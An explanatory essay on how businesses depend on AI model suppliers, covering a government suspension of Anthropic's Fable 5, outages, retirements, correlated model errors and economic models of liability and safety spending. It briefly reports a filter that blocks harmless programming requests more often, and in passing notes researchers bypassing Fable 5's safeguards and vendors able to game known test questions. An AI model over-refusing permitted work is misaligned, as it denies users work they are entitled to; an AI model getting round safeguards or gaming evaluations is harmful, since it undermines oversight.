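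The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, which resells Claude, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same software flaws. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Customers who bought it through a cloud company waited a little longer.

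Businesses could not get around the order by using a routing service, which connects them to many models through one API. Vercel, which runs one, told customers in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that Fable 5 was unavailable but other Claude models still worked. A business that had named a fallback model in advance could move to it automatically. In response to the order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on the nationality of the people who use their AI (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

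Anthropic apologised, but its standard terms let it suspend service for legal reasons without liability, so customers on those terms had to pay for any rerouting and retesting themselves. When service returned, Anthropic had also added a filter that blocks harmless programming requests more often and passes them to an older model, Opus 4.8.

This was a mild test for business chatbots, because few companies can have built much on Fable 5 in the three days it had been on sale, and the older Claude models kept running. The order would have been far more disruptive if it had applied to a model that thousands of chatbots had used for a year.

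Customers outside the United States have more reason to worry. In *Who pulls the plug*, the British law firm Mishcon de Reya warns that the US government can withdraw a model from every non-US user at a few hours' notice. A European airline that moves from Anthropic to OpenAI still faces that risk. It could reduce the risk by keeping an open-weight model on computers in Europe.

### Outages and retirements

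Outages come without notice. On June 10, 2025, ChatGPT and OpenAI's API failed for many users for more than ten hours. OpenAI traced the failure to a routine software update that disconnected many of its servers from the network. Businesses with a second model ready could switch to it, while the others had to wait or put more staff on the phones. OpenAI's standard terms exclude liability for indirect losses, so a shop that lost a day's sales would have had little chance of recovering the money from OpenAI.

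A backup model from a second developer doesn't help if both developers rely on the same cloud and it fails. In October 2025 a fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted many otherwise unrelated services for much of a day. A backup may also be slow when many businesses need it at the same time. *Pricing Online LLM Services with Data-Calibrated Stackelberg Routing Game* (Guo, Bai and Jin, 2025) models customers choosing among suppliers that slow down as they receive more text. On that assumption, thousands of businesses switching to the same backup would slow it down for one another.

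When a developer retires a model, even satisfied customers have to switch. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from its API on July 14, giving customers three months to move. It had released the model as a preview less than two months before the announcement. OpenAI recommended its new GPT-4.1, which it said was at least as good at many tasks, and which cost $2 per million input tokens instead of $75. Customers had to pay for their own rewriting and retesting, but the lower price probably let most of them recover the money quickly.

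Three months is enough for a business that knows about the change and has a set of test questions. A clinic that gets its chatbot from a vendor may learn of the change only if the vendor passes on the notice. If the vendor automatically reroutes requests to another model, as Salesforce does, the chatbot keeps running, and the clinic may not realise that the chatbot needs testing.

### Suppliers that compete with their customers

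Windsurf was more vulnerable than most customers because it competed with Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool. A model developer that competes with a customer earns money from the customer's success but could earn more by taking its users. The developer can favour its own product by giving it new models first, charging it less for computing or reserving capacity for it during a shortage. It may also have good reasons, unrelated to competition, for a decision that hurts a rival, and outsiders can rarely tell which motive led to the decision. Anthropic gave both competitive and other reasons for its decision about Windsurf.

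Chatbot companies on WhatsApp also relied on a competitor, although Meta supplied the messaging channel and not the model. In October 2025 Meta changed the terms of WhatsApp's interface for businesses to exclude general-purpose AI chatbots from January 15, 2026. It said such chatbots strained its systems. The change removed ChatGPT, which OpenAI said more than 50 million people had used on WhatsApp, while Meta's own assistant stayed. OpenAI had about three months' notice and directed its users to its own app. The European Commission opened a competition investigation in December 2025. Meta still allowed businesses to run chatbots for their own customers, so an airline could have kept its support bot on WhatsApp.

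An airline has less to fear from this conflict than its vendor does, because Anthropic doesn't compete with airlines. But a customer-service chatbot vendor may rent its model from a developer that could sell the same product to the same airlines. That vendor might hesitate to complain publicly about a fault or sue over it, and Tarn Air would depend on the vendor to do both.

### What makes leaving easier

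Open-weight models make a business less dependent on the model's developer, and a growing number of companies host them. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 hosting companies on OpenRouter in early 2025 and 90 by the end of the year, and more than 20 of them offered some of the same models. A business whose host raises prices or goes down can switch hosts and keep the same model.

Businesses seem to change hosts readily for a small saving, but need a better reason to change models. Demirer and colleagues found that when one host's price for a model was 10% lower, that host handled about 11% more text. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that across different models, a 10% lower price went with only 0.5–0.7% more use. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because cheap models are often worse and because OpenRouter's software sometimes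 picks the host for the customer.

Two hosts of the same model aren't always interchangeable. One may have a lower limit on prompt length or run the model at lower numerical precision to save money. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) therefore proposes software that chooses the cheapest host among those that recently passed a test on the customer's task.

Routing services reduce the programming needed to change models. OpenRouter charges 5.5% when customers buy credits, which would be about $6,000 on Tarn Air's $110,000. The router also becomes another supplier that can fail or be sold. Stripe, a payments company, agreed in August 2026 to buy OpenRouter, according to DualEntry's *The AI Model Wars Are Creating a Market for Routers* (2026).

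Some businesses go further and build their own systems or models. Costa reports that the bank JPMorgan built an internal system for more than 200,000 employees that can switch between developers' models, and that the retailer Walmart has its own model. Cursor trained its own model on top of an open-weight one from Moonshot. Having its own model frees a company from a developer's prices and schedule for retiring models. But Foster argues in *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) that large developers release open models for strategic reasons and keep much of their power over the companies that build on them. If Moonshot stopped publishing its models, Cursor could keep using the one it already has but would need another source of improvements.

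Developers respond when customers can leave. In *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, Willison (2026) credits competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with forcing Anthropic to drop a plan to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions. Tunguz (2026) notes that OpenAI cut the price of a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80% at the end of July 2026. Anthropic's five largest customers bring in about a quarter of its revenue, so it can't easily afford to lose one.

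These concessions concern price and access. Developers have less incentive to reduce wrong answers, because customers can't compare error rates as easily as prices. A deployer rarely knows its own error rate, let alone the rate it would get from another developer, so it is more likely to switch developers because a model is expensive than because it is unreliable.

### Shared mistakes

A deployer that switches models because of wrong answers may get many of the same ones from the new model. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both got it wrong. In one set of 71 models, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among three wrong answers. In a second set of 349 models,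 the average was 42%, compared with about 13% for random guessing.

Buying from a different developer helped little. On the 71-model set, after allowing for accuracy, two models from the same company matched only about two percentage points more often than two from different companies. Accuracy mattered much more. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the fitted equation predicts they would match about 74% of the time. So the most accurate models, which a dissatisfied customer would probably consider first, also tend to make the most similar mistakes.

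In one case, a model from Google and one from Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no published connection between the two. A customer that wants an independent backup may need to ask what each model was built from.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern outside multiple-choice tests. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini each estimated the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell together exactly. The paper suggests that this is because the models learned from much of the same internet text, went through similar training on human feedback and share a basic design.

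*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) warns against reading too much into such figures. Even models with nothing in common will fail together on hard questions, so whether they agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one expected. This is a good objection to the claim that developers have made their models too alike. It matters less to a deployer, whose customers get the same wrong answer whether the models share a flaw or the question is hard.

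A second supplier is much better protection against an outage, because only one of the two has to work. If each is down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year, and their failures are unrelated, both are down at once for only about 13 minutes a year.

Now suppose Tarn Air uses the second model to check the first, and sends a reply only if the two agree. Each model gets 2% of questions wrong, or 200 in 10,000. If the errors were unrelated, both models would be wrong on 4 of the 10,000, and with three possible wrong answers to each question, they would agree on about one. But suppose the second model also gets half of the first model's 200 missed questions wrong, and gives the same wrong answer as the first on 60% of those. The airline would then mislead 60 passengers instead of 200, but it would have to pay for two models.

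Kim and colleagues found this problem when they used one model to grade others. The grader overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

Switching can still correct a fault specific to one model. FoloToy may have done this with its bear, and a toy company could reasonably look for a model that flatters children less. But if the fault is an outdated page in Tarn Air's document store, both models will give the same wrong rule. An employee who knows the current policy would be a more independent check than a second language model, and so would a few lines of ordinary code that compare each promised refund with the fare rules.

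## How liability rules change spending on safety

Having an employee check a chatbot's refund answers costs money, and so does retraining a model. A company usually takes such precautions only if it would otherwise bear enough of the loss, so liability rules affect how many mistakes happen as well as who pays for them. Economists often recommend putting the loss on the least-cost avoider, the party that could prevent it most cheaply. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes this principle from Steven Shavell's 1987 analysis of accident law. It warns that when several parties can each reduce the harm, any party that bears none of the loss will probably do too little to prevent it.

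### A thousand deployers

The figures in this example are invented. A thousand deployers rent the same model, and its wrong answers cause each of them an average of $1,000 of harm a year. The developer could repair the model for $200,000 a year, which would remove 60% of the harm. Each deployer could also test its own chatbot for $300 a year, which would remove 40% of whatever harm remained.

| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Remaining harm | Total |
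|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Tests only | $300,000 | $600,000 | $900,000 |
| Repair only | $200,000 | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| Both | $500,000 | $240,000 | $740,000 |

The repair alone gives the lowest total. Adding the tests raises it, because after the repair a $300 test prevents only $160 of harm. In these totals, a dollar of harm counts the same as a dollar spent on precaution, which is reasonable for lost refunds. If the harm were injuries to children, a legislator might well prefer both the repair and the tests.

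Suppose the law makes only the deployers pay, and they can't coordinate. Each one spends $300 on testing because that saves it $400. None of them will fund a $200,000 repair that would save it at most $600. The total cost is $900,000, $300,000 more than necessary.

The deployers could instead pay for the repair through the price of the model. If the developer repairs the model and charges each deployer $300 more, each deployer stops testing and pays $700, including $400 for the remaining harm, instead of the $900 it paid before. The developer makes $100,000, and the total falls to $600,000. But a deployer will pay more for a repaired model only if it can tell that the model has improved, and few deployers know their chatbot's error rate.

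If the law makes the developer pay for all the harm, the developer spends $200,000 to avoid $600,000 of it and probably adds about $600 to each deployer's price. The total is again $600,000, and no deployer has to judge how good the repair is. Deployers no longer have a reason to test. This doesn't raise the total here, but if a test cost $100, it would be best to use both precautions, for a total of $540,000. The developer would then have to offer a discount for testing and check that deployers do it.

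Companies rarely pay for all the harm they cause, because many people never complain. A deployer in this example will test only if it expects to pay for at least 75% of the harm ($300 ÷ $400), while the developer will make the repair if it expects to pay for at least a third ($200,000 ÷ $600,000). If half of the injured people claim, the developer will make the repair if it is liable, but no one will take precautions if the deployers are liable instead. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a formal model, where deployers check their systems too little whenever they bear only part of the cost to society.

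Now suppose that the harm comes from outdated documents, which only the deployers can correct. Each deployer again faces $1,000 of expected harm, and a $100 check of its documents would remove 90% of it. If deployers pay for the harm, they all check, and the checks and remaining harm total $200,000. If the developer pays, nobody checks, and the harm stays at $1 million. The developer then raises every deployer's price by about $1,000, and can't charge careful deployers less unless it inspects the documents of a thousand companies.

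### Splitting the revenue

In the example, each precaution has a fixed price and either happens or doesn't. Formal models let companies choose how much to do. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, modelled a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for one field. The two first agree how to split the revenue. The developer then improves the model, and the specialist improves it further. Better quality brings in more revenue, but each further improvement costs more than the last. In a simple version, their profits are:

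developer's profit = s(x + y) − cx²

specialist's profit = (1 − s)(x + y) − dy²

Here x and y are the improvements that the developer and the specialist make, s is the developer's share of the revenue, and c and d set how expensive the improvements are. Each company does best by choosing:

x = s ÷ 2c and y = (1 − s) ÷ 2d

If the two companies split the revenue equally and c and d are both 1, each contributes 0.25, for a total quality of 0.5. A single company that owned both businesses would contribute 0.5 at each stage, for a total quality of 1. Splitting the revenue halves the quality because each company pays the full cost of its own work but receives only half of what that work earns.

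Even a company that can set the revenue split may earn more by leaving some to its partner. If the developer's cost factor is twice the specialist's (c = 2 and d = 1), the developer earns most by taking two-thirds of the revenue, because the remaining third gives the specialist a reason to make improvements, which it can do more cheaply. Laufer and colleagues found that when there are many specialists, some improve the model, some sell it unchanged ("free-riders") and some stay out of the market.

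*Fine-Tuning Games* is about performance and doesn't model liability. Its results apply to safety only if a safer product earns more. Few passengers choose an airline by its chatbot's error rate, so most of the financial reward for safety would have to come from avoiding liability. The paper also assumes that developers share in their business customers' revenue, but in practice they mostly charge by the token.

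### How a weak safety rule can backfire

Two years later, the same researchers added a regulator to the game in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025). In this version, x and y are improvements in safety, and the regulator can set a minimum safety level for the developer's model, the specialist's finished product, or both. The researchers proved that a minimum for the finished product alone can make that product less safe.

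A safety requirement on the specialist can make its product less safe, for example when the developer and the specialist split revenue equally. Without regulation, each company contributes 0.25, safety is 0.5, and each earns 0.1875. Suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, slightly below its existing level. The developer can now contribute nothing, because the specialist must make up the difference or leave the market. The specialist stays because it still makes a tiny profit after contributing the full 0.49. Safety falls to 0.49, and the developer earns 0.245, half of the revenue, at no cost.

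| Minimum safety | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Total safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the specialist | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With this split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the specialist reduces safety, by as much as a quarter when it is just above 0.375. A lower minimum changes nothing, and a higher one improves safety but leaves the specialist no profit.

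Rules that apply to both the developer and the specialist can double safety and leave both companies better off. A promise alone wouldn't achieve this, because once the developer had done its part, the specialist would earn more by doing less than it promised. The law makes the promise credible, which Laufer and colleagues suggest may be why some companies ask for regulation.

Their theorem covers every revenue split that gives both companies a share, as long as costs rise with the square of the improvement. They also solved 49,686 versions of a game that included both safety and performance, and again found that weak rules for the specialist could backfire. In another example, with one developer and three specialists, a rule that applied only to the specialists lowered safety in two of the three fields.

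Business chatbots differ from the game in ways that probably make backfiring less common. A developer sells one model to thousands of businesses in many countries, so it is unlikely to neglect safety just because one country set a low standard for clinics. In the game, the specialist can replace whatever the developer leaves out, but a toy company that can't retrain its bear's model might have to withdraw the bear, and the developer would lose a customer.

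### Competition between deployers

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, found no backfiring in an economic model with several competing deployers. In an example close to Tarn Air, travel agencies rent the same developer's model for chatbots that might give customers bad advice about cancelling a booking. The developer chooses how much safety training to do, then bargains with each agency over its fee. Each agency adds its own safety training and competes with the others for customers. At first, only the agencies bear the losses from accidents, through penalties and lost reputation.

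An agency's cost for each unit it sells is:

cost = a + b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^β

The developer trains on n examples and the agency on k more. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1, because the developer's general examples help less than the agency's own. The number b measures the cost of accidents that training can prevent, β measures how quickly training prevents them, and a covers all other costs. The agency does best by topping up the developer's training to a target K:

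k = K − n^ρ (or zero, if the developer has already reached the target)

K = (βbA ÷ λ)^(1 ÷ (1 + β))

Here λ is the price of one training example, and A measures how much profit the agency loses when its costs rise. Suppose K is 100 and ρ is 0.5. If the developer trains on 2,500 examples, they are worth 50 of the agency's own examples, so the agency adds 50 more. If the developer trains on 10,000, the agency adds none. The developer's extra work can replace the agency's, but it never reduces the total.

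Competition generally makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. Those gains cancel out across the industry, so a cartel would spend less. With ten agencies, moderately similar services (γ = 0.5 in Tsoy's notation) and β = 1, the equations give a target twice the cartel's.

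More competitors don't always bring more safety. In the same example, going from two agencies to ten lowers each one's target by about a third, because each sells less and so gains less from lower costs.

The developer may spend too little on safety, because its work helps every deployer and it recovers only part of the benefit in fees. In the thousand-deployer example, the repair saves the deployers $500,000 compared with testing. If the developer can recover half of this through higher fees, it gets $250,000, which is enough to justify the repair, but at 30% it gets only $150,000 and doesn't make it. In Tsoy's model, the developer spends more if it charges by subscription than if it charges by the token.

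Tsoy compares several ways for a government to raise spending on safety:

| Policy | Effect on total safety | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard for the deployer's chatbot | Rises if the standard is stricter than what the companies would do anyway | Lower profits, and some deployers may give up the chatbot |
| Audits that set a minimum for the developer's model | Never falls, but a modest minimum may only replace the deployers' own work | A strict minimum may drive the developer out of the market |
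| Higher fines for accidents | Rises; if β = 1, an agency's target doubles when b quadruples | Lower profits |
| Subsidies for safety training | Rises if the money goes to the party whose training determines the total | Cost to taxpayers |

No policy is best in every case. The comparison assumes that the government enforces its rules perfectly, the agencies are alike, and the accidents are minor rather than catastrophic.

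Tsoy attributes the absence of backfiring to a more realistic treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The timing of the bargaining probably matters too. In the 2025 game, the companies split the revenue before doing any work, so the developer earns nothing extra by lowering the specialist's cost of complying with a rule. In Tsoy's game, they bargain over fees after the developer has trained the model, so agencies will pay more for a model that saves them work. Bargaining after training is closer to how developers sell access to models.

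#### Moving liability between companies

One of Tsoy's results challenges the cases for both deployer and developer liability. If the law moves part of an existing liability from the agencies to the developer, the developer raises its fees, and spending on safety and everyone's profits stay the same. In the thousand-deployer example, likewise, the total was $600,000 whether the deployers paid for the repair through prices or the law made the developer pay for the harm.

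The result depends on the companies being able to bargain over both the fee and the agency's own safety work. A clinic that accepts standard terms and doesn't know its chatbot's error rate can't bargain this way, so the choice of who is liable probably matters most for small deployers. A bank that spends millions on a model and employs people to test it can undo much of the legal assignment of liability by contract.

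In Tsoy's model, making companies pay for harm that nobody paid for before raises safety spending if training can prevent most of the harm. If it can't, the new liability mainly makes the business less profitable, and the companies may spend less on safety.

### Companies that cannot pay

These models assume that every company can pay what it owes. Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it has too little money to compensate the people it harms. Shavell explains that such a company ignores any liability above what it owns. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds this problem among start-ups that sell AI legal help.

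Suppose the maker of the talking bear has $100,000, and the bear has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $10 million injury. The expected harm is $10,000 a year, but the company can lose only $100,000, so its expected loss is $100 a year. A $2,000 safeguard that halves the risk would prevent $5,000 of expected harm but save the company only $50, so the company won't buy it, however strict the law is. The developer can't make up for this through its fees, because the toy company won't pay for safety that saves it so little.

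A company that can pay ordinary claims may still be judgment-proof in a catastrophe, meaning it could not pay the full damages. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports strong evidence of this problem in studies of environmental liability, and some evidence that compulsory insurance can help. The law would have to require the insurance because a company has little reason to insure against a loss it will never pay.

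### Joint liability

Joint and several liability, which the EU's product rules already use, lets an injured person collect the whole sum owed from any company that shares the fault. Under the alternative, proportionate liability, each company pays only its own share. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a $100,000 loss for which the victim is 1% at fault, one company 1% and another 98%. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect $99,000 from the company with 1% of the fault.

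In the bear example, joint liability would give the developer a strong reason to care whether the toy company's product is safe. If the developer were slightly at fault for the injury, it could have to pay the $9.9 million that the toy company couldn't. Its expected loss would be $9,900 a year, and the safeguard would cut that by $4,950. The developer could therefore pay for the $2,000 safeguard, require the toy company to install it, or refuse to supply toy companies. But a developer that had done nothing wrong would pay nothing, so joint liability doesn't help if the toy company alone is at fault and can't pay.

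US evidence gives some reason to doubt that joint liability makes companies more careful. Most states have restricted it, and *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability* (Carvell, Currie and MacLeod, 2012) found that accidental death rates fell where they did, which suggests that companies and other potential defendants took more care. The paper also showed, contrary to earlier theory, that restricting joint liability can make parties with little money more careful. One possible reason is that a victim who can collect all the damages from a rich company may not bother to sue a poor one.

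This evidence comes from actual deaths, so it is stronger than a theorem about an imaginary market. But the states that changed their laws may have differed from the others in ways that also affected accidents, and most accidental deaths have little in common with a wrong answer from a chatbot. Carvell and colleagues' theory implies that the best rule depends on whether anyone can observe how careful each party was, and on how the parties' actions combine to cause the harm. Outsiders can rarely observe either in AI supply chains.

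Some courts compromise by having the remaining parties share whatever an insolvent one can't pay. In one American case, parties that were 10% and 40% at fault paid 20% and 80%. Under this rule, a developer would pay more if a toy company went bankrupt, but any other company at fault would share the cost.

Proportionate liability also depends on juries dividing fault sensibly. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented cases, such as one in which an AI system deleted a business's data. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that software can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, the victim or the user got a larger share than before.

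Most of those increases in the victim's or user's share of blame were no larger than they would be if everyone's share grew in proportion, but in 26 judgments the increase was larger. When jurors move blame to the victim or the user, the company that deployed the AI pays for less of the harm and has less reason to prevent it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. Their cases didn't include a separate developer, because they expect developers and deployers to divide the loss by contract.

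### Testing the theories

The results of Laufer and colleagues and of Tsoy are theorems. They must be true if their assumptions hold, but they can't establish that real companies behave that way. The 49,686 games are calculations from the same kind of assumptions, so they are no closer to observations of real companies. Each result predicts something that researchers could check:

| Prediction | Current support | Data that would test it |
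|---|---|---|
| A weak standard for deployers alone lowers safety | Theorem and simulations | Error rates of the underlying models and of the finished chatbots, before and after such a standard |
| Moving liability between companies changes only fees | Theorem | Fees, liability caps and error rates before and after a change in the law, separately for small and large deployers |
| Adding competitors can lower each deployer's spending on safety | Theorem | Safety budgets and sales of similar businesses in markets with few and many rivals |
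| Companies that can't pay take less care | Theory, and studies of environmental liability | Error rates of chatbots that use the same model but belong to companies with different assets and insurance |
| Restricting joint liability makes companies more careful | Theory, and American death rates | Error rates and injuries under different rules for the same kind of chatbot |

Colorado's law on automated decisions may soon provide a test. According to Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*, the law divides fault between developers and deployers in discrimination cases, without adding joint liability. It also voids contracts that make one company cover another's own discrimination. This will make it harder for the developer of a hiring tool to pass its liability on to employers. The law will start on time only if the attorney general finishes the necessary rules by January 1, 2027, according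 to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026).

If Tsoy is right, the developers of such tools will mostly raise their fees. If the old contracts protected them from losses they could have prevented cheaply, the tools should also discriminate less. To test this, researchers would need to compare tools covered by Colorado's law with similar ones outside it, such as chatbots that only answer questions. Comparing Colorado with other states wouldn't be enough, because a developer that improves its tool for Colorado will probably sell the same version everywhere. A comparison between states could work for deployers' own testing, which is more local.

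Error rates would be a better measure of safety than safety budgets. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that companies and insurers facing liability sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers, and that they hide findings about failures so that nobody can use them as evidence of negligence. Cyber insurance has already had this problem. A company could therefore report a larger budget for "AI risk" while its chatbot made as many mistakes as before.

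An outside tester could ask 100 chatbots the same 1,000 questions every few months. A drop from 20 errors to 10 in one chatbot could be chance, but a drop from 2,000 to 1,000 across all 100 almost certainly wouldn't be. The tester would have to keep the questions secret, because otherwise vendors could correct only those 1,000 answers.
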